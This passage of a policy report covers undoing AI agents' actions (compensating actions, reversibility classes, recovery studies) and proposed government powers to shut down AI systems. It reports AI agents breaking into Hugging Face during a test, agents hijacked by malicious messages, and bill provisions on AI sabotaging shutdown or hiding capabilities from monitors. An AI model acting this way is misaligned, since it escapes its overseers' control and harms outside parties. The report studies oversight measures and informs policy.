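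Deleting only the false number may not be enough either. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, describes how deleted information can survive in summaries, search indexes and learned routines. One design in the survey withdraws everything derived from a deleted source and restores only the entries it can validate. But the design needs a record of which entries came from which source, and agents often destroy that record when they condense their notes.

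Restoring an agent does not undo its outside actions. It also removes the agent's record of what it did after the checkpoint, though the bank and the supplier still have theirs, so the agent can repeat a payment. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected reports of related problems from twelve agent frameworks. To prevent this, the host should keep its list of outside actions separate from the checkpoint and give that list to each agent before restarting it.

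### Undoing a purchase

Suppose the office manager asks for 40 boxes of paper and the agent orders 400. By the time anyone notices, the agent has paid and the supplier has shipped the boxes. Restoring the agent from a saved copy would not undo the order, the payment or the shipment. Each needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets the earlier one.

| Step | Effect | Compensating action | What may remain |
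|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The supplier reserves 400 boxes | Cancel the order | Another buyer went elsewhere |
| Payment | €4,000 leaves the firm's account | Refund the payment | Bank fees, or a bill the firm could not pay in the meantime |
| Shipment | The boxes travel to the firm | Return the boxes | Transport costs and damaged goods |

The host would normally undo the steps in reverse order, because the supplier is unlikely to issue a refund before the boxes are on their way back, and both sides need the order record until the refund has arrived. Software engineers call this a saga, which splits a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with a compensating action.

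Rollback in Tallam's five-plane architecture, a design for controlling agents in companies, combines a saga with a checkpoint. If s₀ is the agent's saved state and the agent has since taken actions a₁, a₂ and a₃, a full rollback in reverse order is

a₃⁻¹, then a₂⁻¹, then a₁⁻¹, then restore s₀

where a₃⁻¹ stands for the compensating action for a₃. Of the architecture's six ways to intervene in an agent's work, rollback makes the heaviest demands on the surrounding software, because every connected system has to offer compensating actions. A rule that permits an action also permits its compensation if the conditions for the action later cease to hold. This matters after an emergency revocation. If the host has cancelled the agent's bank and supplier tokens, it may also have lost the means to request a refund. It therefore needs a separate credential that allows refunds and cancellations but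 no new purchases.

### Finding out what happened before undoing it

Compensation also requires knowing which steps took effect. A bank may carry out a payment and lose its connection before it can confirm. Without confirmation, an agent may pay twice because it assumes the payment failed, or request a refund for a payment that never happened because it assumes the payment succeeded. *UndoBench* (2026) includes lost confirmations in a test of agents' ability to recover, which it measures separately from their ability to do the task. It has 36 business workflows and 36 faults, placed at different points before and after an outside change.

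Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, measured how often agents do harm when they try to recover. In recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that agents use by writing short programs, they looked for programs that had failed after changing something, such as adding an item to a shopping cart. They then compared the apps' databases before the failure, after it and at the end of the run. In 30 of the 143 confirmed cases they could judge, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end. The rate is 24.6% when weighted to represent the whole collection of runs, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

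Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries duplicated something, such as an order. Four destroyed existing data, such as the contents of a cart the user had filled earlier, and six made a new mistake, such as buying the wrong product. Nearly all the confirmed cases involved the shopping app. More than half of them came from one setup of a single small model, and most of the others came from models released before 2025, so the rate may not hold for current agents. Some of the new mistakes might have happened even without the initial failure.

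The usual protection against duplicates is to give each operation an identifier, so that the service can recognise a second request and ignore it. In a pilot with 17 cases, this did not detectably reduce harm, because the model often issued a new identifier for the same operation. Trofimov and Novikov also examined recognising repeats by their content. This would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly the system compared requests. But identical requests can be legitimate, for example when a firm owes two identical payments, and the method would also have matched changes that the task required in 30 cases.

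A simpler precaution is to check the outside system before retrying. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that this check significantly reduced duplicate effects in every setting it tested. After an incident, a host could also compare its log with the bank's before compensating for anything. It also seems safer to have a fixed program issue the refunds than the misbehaving agent.

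### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Tallam classifies actions as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable before agents take them, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) also distinguishes restoring the earlier state exactly from compensating for a change. Exact restoration requires that somebody recorded the earlier state in full, that the principal can write it back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

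| Class | Test | Examples | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The principal can restore the earlier state exactly | Editing a private file that has a saved copy | The agent may act and then report it |
| Compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known cost | Booking a hotel room that the firm can cancel for a fee | The agent asks first or stays within an approved budget |
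| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or adequately make up for it | Sending a customer list to a stranger; deleting the only copy of a file | A person must authorise each action |

Waghmare and Sufi use two more classes, one for actions with no effect and one for actions that are hard to recover from, such as changing who has access to a system. They applied all five classes to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They classed 333 tools as having no effect, 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover from and 115 as irreversible. Irreversible tools therefore make up 57% of the 203 that change anything. The protocol's own labels can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but not as compensable.

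These classifications are only drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 tools with suggestions from an AI system, his ratings matched the originals for 75 and were stricter for 67. Some disagreements were about whether to count outsiders who might notice a change. If each host decided such questions for itself, a rule for "irreversible actions" would cover different actions on different platforms.

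An action's class can also depend on circumstances that aren't clear from the tool's name. In one test, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. An email is reversible while it is a draft but not once somebody has read it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) notes that people may already have read an email by the time the sender recalls it, so classifying an action requires considering its effects in the world as well as in the database.

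### Preparing the undo in advance

Darapaneni and colleagues propose requiring every tool with a reversible effect to offer a compensating action, and requiring the agent's manifest, the file listing what the agent may do, to name that action. An automatic safety system could then call it directly, without waiting for a person to open a support request. Irreversible actions, such as deleting a record or serving a legal notice, would need review first.

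*CoAgent* (2026) builds reversal into each tool. One part of the tool saves whatever a later reversal would need, another carries out the action, and a third reverses it. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool copies its structure and contents, because nothing could reconstruct them afterwards. For payments and outside emails, which *CoAgent* treats as unrecoverable, the software makes an agent wait until the agents ahead of it have committed their work.

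*CoAgent*, however, was designed for conflicts between agents working at the same time, and it erases the saved material when an agent's session commits. A regulator who discovered a fault a week later would have nothing to restore from. A platform rule would therefore have to specify how long hosts must keep the material needed to reverse an agent's actions, but keeping copies of deleted databases for months would raise the same privacy problems as keeping detailed logs.

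Other designs plan how to undo a whole task. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which prepares compensating actions when it plans a workflow and runs them in reverse if the workflow fails, and STRATUS, which gives a dedicated agent a list of executed actions to undo. Such systems need a safe rule for tools they don't recognise. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) assumes that a tool has no side effects if the software can't find a compensating action for it. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat unknown tools as irreversible. That will interrupt some harmless work, but it is the better default for a critical platform, since a missing compensating action may mean that the tool's effects can't be undone.

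Chan and colleagues consider the infrastructure that rollback needs outside the agent, including a means of reversing an action and a way for affected people to request a reversal. For example, the operator of a messaging channel could withdraw a malicious message before it hijacked more agents. Two firms could also agree that a deal between their agents will lapse if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. Banks already reverse some payments and social networks already take down posts, but they might have to handle far more requests if hijacked agents became common.

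### Twenty-seven works out of 435

Ding and colleagues classified 435 mostly recent works related to agents with lasting memory by the operations each work covers. Of these, 269 cover retrieving stored information and 27 cover rollback. No work from before 2025 covered rollback, and only 9.5% of those from 2026 did.

The count of 27 covers works on reversing a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues expect the last of these to be much rarer than the total suggests. The count is also imprecise. When a second person classified 236 of the works, the two people agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as involving rollback. But even if the true number were three times as high, rollback would appear in less than a third as many works as retrieval.

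The count reflects what researchers have studied and does not show what share of commercial platforms can roll back their agents. Many of the works are benchmarks or theoretical papers, which do not need a rollback function, and database engineers have long known how to restore data and reverse unfinished transactions. It is more worrying for a regulator that none of the classified works reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. *UndoBench* and measurements by Trofimov and Novikov, both published after the survey, begin to fill this gap, though in simulated settings. Lawmakers who required rollback today would therefore have little evidence for setting a target.

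### How 5,000 bad actions can grow

In the earlier revocation example, 1,000 agents with five-minute tokens could still take 5,000 actions. Suppose all of these are wrong. Some will prompt further actions. For example, a wrong payment may lead a bookkeeping agent to mark an invoice as settled and a purchasing agent to order more stock.

Let b be the average number of further wrong actions that each one triggers. The original 5,000 lead to 5,000b more, those lead to 5,000b², and so on. If b is below 1, the expected total is

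5,000 × (1 + b + b² + …) = 5,000 / (1 − b)

With b = 0.5, this gives 10,000 actions. If 5% are irreversible, 500 remain after the host has successfully undone everything else.

| b | Expected total | Irreversible actions, at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 0.8 | 25,000 | 1,250 |
| 0.9 | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 or more | No finite limit | No finite limit |

When b reaches 1, each round of wrong actions produces another of the same size, and the total keeps growing until someone stops the agents or they run out of things to do. Ten further rounds would bring the total to 55,000 if b is 1, or to about 161,000 if b is 1.2. The host therefore has to halt the spread before undoing anything, or new errors may appear faster than it can correct the old ones.

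When b is just below 1, small changes in it have a large effect on the total. Reducing b from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total, which could justify requiring agents to check a payment with the bank before they act on another agent's report of it. A host could estimate b from past incidents if its log links each action to the one that prompted it.

The 5% figure is an assumption and could be far too low. If the irreversible share of actions matched the 57% that Waghmare and Sufi found among tools that change something, about 5,700 of the 10,000 would remain. Agents use some tools much more than others, so the share of irreversible actions on a real host may differ from that 57%. The share also rises with time. For example, a payment that the bank can recall until 17:00 is much harder to reverse after that.

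Undoing the other 9,500 actions would also be a large job. If a tenth of them each needed 15 minutes of a person's time, the work would take about 240 hours, or six people for a week. If 2% of the reversals went wrong, they would create 190 new errors.

### Innocent work and other people's reliance

Waghmare and Sufi tested undoing an agent's change to a file that someone else had since edited. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased a colleague's later paragraph in all four variants of the test. A method that compared the saved copy with the later versions removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also destroyed a row someone had added later. The database then looked exactly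 as it had at the start, so a test that checks only whether the original state has returned would count this as a success.

The same problem grows with the number of agents. If the host restored all 2,000 suspects from the earlier freeze example to their state of an hour before, the 1,980 healthy agents would forget up to 119,000 actions in total, and many agents might repeat their actions unless they had a list of them. If the agents share files and customers, undoing one agent's work can also disrupt what another built on it. Tallam suggests checking for such conflicts, but leaves compensation among agents working at the same time as an open problem.

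People outside the platform may also have relied on an action, so a platform's technical ability to reverse it does not settle who should bear the loss. The paper supplier may have paid for transport or turned away another customer because it believed the order was genuine. English law, for example, may let an innocent recipient of a mistaken payment keep money they have already spent in good faith on something they would not otherwise have bought.

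### Final payments and card chargebacks

Payment systems deliberately limit reversals. If a sender could cancel any payment days later, the recipient could not safely spend the money, and one bank's failure could undo payments among many others. The EU's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 therefore protects transfer orders that have entered a designated payment system, even if the sender becomes insolvent, and the system's rules set the moment after which nobody can revoke them. The sender's bank can still ask for the money back, but that requires a new payment in the other direction and often the recipient's consent. A host therefore cannot roll back a settled bank transfer and can only attempt a compensating action.

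With cards, by contrast, the cardholder's bank can take a disputed payment back through the merchant's bank. This is called a chargeback, and the merchant can contest it with evidence. US federal law gives consumers the right to dispute billing errors on credit cards, generally within 60 days of the statement, and the card networks' rules add grounds for dispute. Merchants accept the risk of chargebacks when they sign up to take cards. If a merchant has gone out of business, its bank usually has to cover the loss.

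Agent platforms could copy parts of this system. Merchants could agree in advance to accept reversals of agents' purchases, with a deadline and a neutral way to judge the evidence. But Chan and colleagues expect merchants to resist, because demand would be harder to predict if agents' orders were cancelled at widely varying rates. The paper supplier might charge agents more or refuse to ship until the deadline had passed.

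Existing card protections also fit agents' mistakes poorly, because they work best for fraud or undelivered goods. If the firm has given its agent permission to buy paper and the supplier delivers all 400 boxes, the bank could reasonably treat the payment as authorised. Many of the statutory rights protect only consumers. Chargebacks handle disputes individually, whereas a faulty model update could produce thousands of claims with the same cause on the same morning.

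### Rollback as a weapon

An operator facing an investigation could also use rollback to hide evidence. Restoring its agents to a state from before the incident would delete the memory that shows why they acted. The copies a host makes when it freezes agents protect against this, as long as the person who orders the rollback can't alter those copies or the log.

Rollback could also reverse valid deals. Suppose a firm's agent buys 100 tonnes of copper at a fair price and the price falls the next day. The firm could claim that its agent had malfunctioned and ask the platform to cancel the purchase. If such claims succeeded easily, the firm would keep its gains when prices rose and pass its losses to the seller when they fell. A reversal should require evidence of a fault that existed when the agent made the deal. Someone who does not profit from the outcome should judge that evidence, and the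 other party should have a chance to object.

Even honest users may become careless if they expect someone else to fix their agents' mistakes. Chan and colleagues call this moral hazard and suggest handling it as insurers do, by charging a premium for access to rollback and making users pay part of each loss. They also ask whether access should depend on how reliable the agent has been, which would give hosts a reason to test agents before connecting them to a bank.

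### What a rule could demand

A useful rule would test each of the three operations separately. Companies already set two targets for recovering from ordinary computer failures: the longest acceptable outage and the largest acceptable loss of recent data. A regulator could require the hypothetical host to restore 2,000 agents within an hour and lose no more than 15 minutes of work. To test how well the host reverses outside effects, the regulator could measure how many test payments it recovered within a day, how many it duplicated, and whether it preserved changes other people made in the meantime.

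Rollback tests should include lost confirmations, corrupted memory and services that don't respond, because a host learns little about real failures by rehearsing only clean ones. NIS2's detailed rules already require large cloud providers to test their backups. A rule for agents would extend these tests to compensating actions, with cooperation from at least the banks and other services that agents use most.

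*Delays before irreversible actions* would give the host time to notice a fault. If 5% of the host's 200,000 actions a minute were irreversible, there would be 10,000 a minute, too many for people to approve. With an automatic ten-minute hold, like the one suggested earlier for large payments, a freeze could still stop about 100,000 of them. Human approval could then cover only the most harmful, such as very large payments or the deletion of patient records. The hold would not help with faults that take longer than ten minutes to discover, and some actions, such as a hospital's emergency order for blood, could not wait that long.

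Under British payment law, banks may hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Most payments still go through at once because the delay requires suspicion. Hosts could briefly hold all irreversible actions and, like the banks, hold those that look unusual for longer.

*Compensation funds* would cover harm that cannot be undone. If each of the 500 irreversible actions in the example had cost someone €500, the total would be €250,000, or about 0.3% of the host's €80 million annual revenue. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to reimburse many people who were tricked into sending a bank transfer to scammers, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks usually split the cost equally. A fund for agent platforms could similarly pay victims first and settle liability with hosts and model providers afterwards.

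The size of the fund would depend more on faults shared by many hosts than on claims in an average year. One bad model update could cause claims at every host that used the model, so a fund that could pay for one host's mistakes might run out. Contributions could rise with the reach of a host's permissions and the number of agents that share a model, and fall for hosts that had passed their recovery tests. Compensation also can't undo some harms, such as an agent publishing a patient's confidential diagnosis, because the people who read the diagnosis will still know it.

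## Government orders to suspend or shut down AI systems

A host that can freeze its agents may decide not to, because its customers would lose a day's work and some of them may leave. To overrule the host, a government needs legal power to order a freeze. The United States has no statute for this purpose, and when the Commerce Department wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's AI models in June 2026, it used export law. Legislators in Washington and London have proposed dedicated powers, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. The proposals differ most over who decides, what that person must prove and who can object.

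### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The most detailed U.S. proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would give new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA.

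Summaries of the bill often differ from its wording. For example, Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives the maximum penalty as $20 million per violation, but the bill sets it per day. The text that Lieu's office posted is dated 13 July, ten days before the bill's introduction. Its provisions on thresholds, penalties and testing match the account of the introduced bill in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

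The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. To be a "covered entity", a company must operate such a system, or another system that incorporates it, and offer the technology to others, for instance as a hosted service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned a combined total of at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

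The sponsors refer to "developers" in their press release, but a company could meet this definition without having developed anything. A large agent platform that runs on another firm's model could qualify. It might dispute how much of its revenue comes from the model, since customers also pay for storage, connectors and support, and the bill doesn't explain how to divide subscription revenue. The hypothetical host, with €80 million in revenue, is well below the threshold. Its model provider is probably above it, and an order to the provider could stop all 200,000 of the host's agents.

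Lieu said in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). This is true of a copy on somebody's own computer, which the developer can't switch off. But the bill's definitions contain no exception for open weights, so a company that earned $500 million from hosting an expensive open-weight model would seem to be covered for its own service.

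The thresholds could also change, because the secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Each update would have to take into account the burden on small businesses, the need to cover work with national-security uses, and how companies distribute model weights. The first deadline looks hard for CISA to meet, given how long its incident-reporting rule has taken.

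### What the companies would have to be able to do

A covered company would need the technical ability to stop inference (running the model to produce output), revoke users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Suspending a pattern of use comes closest to freezing an agent population. For example, a provider might block every request that involves a faulty payment connector without affecting other agents.

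When writing the detailed rules, the secretary would also have to consider milder measures, including slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving the operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version is only one part of rollback as the previous section described it. The bill does not require anyone to restore agents' memory or recover payments, and it does not mention the credentials that agents hold. Stopping all model calls also would not stop a payment that an agent had already scheduled.

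When writing the rules, the secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The separate clause on emergency orders requires only that the action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A court might decide that closing operating theatres is disproportionate, but the clause does not mention harm caused by the order itself. A small amendment could repeat the infrastructure duty in that clause, which would matter a great deal to hospitals.

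### From the finding to the court

Before giving an order, the secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of event count:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
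- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill lets officials act only after an event has occurred, although Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a power over models that the government "deems too dangerous", which suggests that they could act on a prediction. The event need not be serious, because only the second kind of event has a damage threshold. If an agent follows a forged instruction and sends €412.60 to a fraudster, it has arguably pursued a goal that its operator did not intend. A bad update that makes thousands of agents misread decimal points involves no such goal, so officials would probably have to wait until it caused $100 million in damage.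 The hypothetical host's agents can pay out €1 billion a day, so they could reach that figure within two and a half hours.

An order would then proceed as follows.

| When | Step |
|---|---|
| On receiving the order | The company slows, suspends or stops the system, or takes another proportionate measure |
| As soon as practicable | It preserves the model's weights and telemetry (technical records of the system's operation), tells operators and users how the order affects them as far as practicable, and confirms that it has complied |
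| After the confirmation | CISA verifies compliance by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review |
| Within 48 hours of the order | The company may ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force |
| Within five days of that request | The secretary decides; silence counts as refusal |
| Within 60 days of the order | The company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review it |

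The secretary must also report to Congress on the incident and the order, though the bill sets no deadline for this.

A company that uses the full 48 hours may wait a week for the secretary's answer. The company could instead go straight to court, because the text does not require it to ask the secretary first. Under general administrative law, the court could suspend the order while it considers the case.

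Preserving weights and telemetry helps investigators, but the most useful evidence may be the agents' memory and payment records, which the host holds. If the order goes to a model provider, the bill does not require the host to preserve either unless the host is also covered.

A company that breaches the emergency provisions could have to pay up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. At that rate, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would owe a year's revenue from the technology after 25 days. The maximum for other violations is $2 million a day.

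The proposed Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for a restart, so a company could fix the fault and still need the secretary or a court to let it resume. Emergency orders for the electricity grid, by contrast, lapse after 15 days unless the government renews them.

### Incidents that begin in a test

Covered incidents must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. Without this exclusion, a developer could receive a shutdown order for bad behaviour that it provoked in a laboratory test.

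The exclusion also casts doubt on whether the bill covers the breach that prompted it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and Broadband Breakfast notes that one of the models involved was unreleased, whereas the bill concerns technology that companies offer to others. The government could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had left it, so the break-in happened outside the test. OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still running and counted as "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Lieu has also cited later hacks by Anthropic's and Meta's models as a reason to act quickly, but those happened during cybersecurity testing too. The bill could settle the question with a sentence that ends the exclusion when a system affects an outside party without permission.

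At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January. Otherwise, he and Moran will have to reintroduce it, though Lieu would then have more influence over the House's agenda. He also plans to release a bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure by the end of the year (Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*).

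### Britain's "last-resort" amendment

The British Labour MP Alex Sobel, working with the campaign group ControlAI, tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that MPs debated in June. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems in it.

The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had caused or contributed to a "security or operational compromise" of important computer systems, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Such a risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Under this test, unlike the American bill's, a harmless act of concealment would not be enough, but officials could act before the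 harm occurred.

The amendment has no revenue threshold. If the hypothetical host ran in a British data centre and served 40 British hospitals, the minister could have its agents shut down. But an order against the whole data centre would also stop other companies' work.

Sobel's clause deals with preparation and restarting more practically than the American bill does. Data-centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could resume only once they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate.

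The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for AI in September. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available or somebody developed it elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, relaying the BBC). This is a good reason to doubt that closing British data centres would stop an attack from abroad. The argument is weaker if faulty agents running in Britain disrupt British hospitals, because a local shutdown would stop those agents.

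Ministers have not ruled out every such power. A week before the rejection, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. The bill debated in June also contained a general power to give directions in the interests of national security, which might apply to an agent host that the bill already regulated.

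### The June export order

The American government had by then shown that it could remove a model from the market without a kill-switch law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so American customers lost the models as well. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

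Export law is poorly suited to this purpose. It regulates who receives a technology, so it provides no graduated responses to an agent that misbehaves and no plan for the services that depend on that agent. It also gives companies little protection, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the department had to use the law "awkwardly" and presents the bill as a remedy.

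Yet the bill might not have authorised the June order. A dangerous capability is a covered incident only if the system conceals it or something else on the list happens. The bill also does not limit the Commerce Department's existing powers. A future administration that could not show an incident had occurred might use export law again, and the company would then have none of the bill's rights to reconsideration and review.

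### Going to court first

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would require the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October, and The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes its main terms. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. They also had reason to be wary of a shutdown rule drafted by a company that had recently lost two models to a government order. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

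| | AI Kill Switch Act | UK amendment | June export order | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in early December 2026 | In committee | Rejected by the government in September | Over; models returned on 1 July | Circulated in Congress; Anthropic promised changes |
| Ground for acting | A covered incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI-related compromise poses a catastrophic risk | Control of exports | Imminent catastrophic risk |
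| Who decides first | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of State | Commerce Department | A court |
| What the order can stop | A system, an account or a pattern of use | A data centre or AI systems in it | Foreign nationals' access; in practice, everyone's | A model |

Requiring court approval need not cause a long delay. U.S. federal judges can already grant a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, usually for up to 14 days, if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The standard of proof may be a larger obstacle. Early in an incident, officials may know only that several hundred agents are behaving strangely, which would make it hard to prove that a catastrophe is imminent.

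The two approaches could be combined. Officials could order a pause of, say, 72 hours on reasonable suspicion, and a judge would have to approve any extension on stronger evidence. A short pause does less damage, so weaker evidence can justify it. But pausing a service like hospital scheduling for even a few hours can be dangerous, so the order should name a fallback.

### Is an order fast enough?

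Supporters of the Kill Switch Act point out that no law currently requires developers of powerful models to keep a working way to stop them, even as companies give those models control over payments and other systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, compares such controls to the brakes that let cars travel fast. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI down. Although the idea is popular, it is harder to decide when an official may shut down a system that hospitals need.

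A government order would often come too late. In the earlier example, a spreading fault reached all 200,000 agents in about two and a quarter hours. Officials from three departments could take that long to agree on what had happened. The bill's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents would not help.

Supporters can reply that the company should act first and that the order is for a company that refuses or hesitates. The duty to build and maintain a shutdown capability would then matter more than the government's power to invoke it. In one slower incident, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were active for days, but for most of that time nobody outside OpenAI could have said which company to order to stop. For faster faults, a regulator and a host could agree in advance on when the host must freeze payment agents without waiting for an order, much as exchanges publish the price falls that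 halt trading.

### Misuse and the "internet kill switch"

The United States had a similar debate in 2010, when Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper proposed letting the president declare a cyber emergency and impose measures on critical infrastructure. Opponents called it an "internet kill switch". The sponsors replied that a 1934 law already let the president close communications facilities during war or the threat of war, and that their bill was narrower. A revised version in 2011 expressly denied the government any power to shut down the internet. Neither bill became law. The 2010 bill limited each emergency to 30 days unless the president extended it, a safeguard that the AI Kill Switch Act lacks.

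The government must make a finding, consult, and act proportionately, and its orders are subject to court review. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) therefore exaggerates in its headline when it warns that the government could shut AI down "on a whim". The concern still has some basis in the text. The secretary both determines whether an incident has occurred and decides the company's request to reconsider. Nonpublic information the company submits is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so customers and journalists might struggle to check the government's account.

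The risk of political abuse is greatest with the mildest measures. Suspending one newspaper's account might attract little notice, whereas shutting down a popular model would anger thousands of businesses and probably end in court within hours. The capabilities in the bill include suspending any account that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or even the provider's terms of service. The secretary could order this only after a covered incident and if it was proportionate. However, the bill gives the right to ask for reconsideration to the covered company, not the newspaper, and the company may prefer losing one customer to fighting the government.

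Several additions would reduce this danger without slowing the first response. An order could expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it. A customer whose account the government singled out could have the same right to object as the company. The secretary could publish the reasons for the order, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Sobel's requirement to report to Parliament within seven days would also be stronger than the American bill's reporting requirement, which has no deadline.

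Another worry is that companies may build only what the law requires. A provider could satisfy the bill with controls over its model while hosts still had no reliable way to revoke agents' credentials or undo their payments. Courts and insurers might then accept compliance as proof of adequate care. The yearly updates could add only limited requirements, because the bill's list of capabilities concerns access to a model. States could set stricter rules, since the bill contains no general ban on them. Lieu wants federal AI standards to be a minimum, but the competing FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in several areas. One of its sponsors has since promised to preserve more protective state laws.

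### Who pays for a mistaken shutdown

The AI Kill Switch Act has no compensation clause. A company could claim that a shutdown took its property without the payment the US Constitution requires, but courts are often reluctant to award compensation when the government acts to prevent danger. The grid law offers an alternative model, which lets electricity companies recover the substantial and prudent costs of obeying an emergency order if they cannot recover those costs through prices.

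Sobel's amendment would let the High Court order compensation, but the right to apply would arise only when officials use enforcement powers, such as closing premises, against an operator they believe has broken the rules or is about to. An operator that obeyed the original order at once would have to challenge it through ordinary judicial review, where damages are rare.

Compensating only the operator would in any case leave most of the loss uncovered. If an order stopped the hypothetical host for a week, the host would lose about €1.5 million in revenue. At the earlier figure of €10 an hour for an idle invoice agent, the 200,000 agents' owners would lose €336 million, not counting the hospitals. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this continuity problem for business customers. A government is unlikely to promise full compensation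 on that scale, because the cost might discourage officials from acting when they should. It could still pay customers who suffered serious losses from an order that a court later found unjustified. It could also require hosts to say in their contracts what happens to fees, data and half-finished tasks when an order arrives.

### Customers in other countries

Foreign customers would have even less say. If an American order stopped a model everywhere, a German hospital whose agents used the model would receive notice only "to the extent practicable" and could not petition the secretary. The German government might consider the shutdown a mistake and be unable to reverse it.

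On 16 June, four days after the export order, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, raised the loss of Fable 5 in the debate on the British bill and asked how the government would protect public services from decisions made abroad (UK Parliament). ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* has an apt title for a country that imports most of its AI, because a domestic power to stop a system does not let the country keep a foreign one running.

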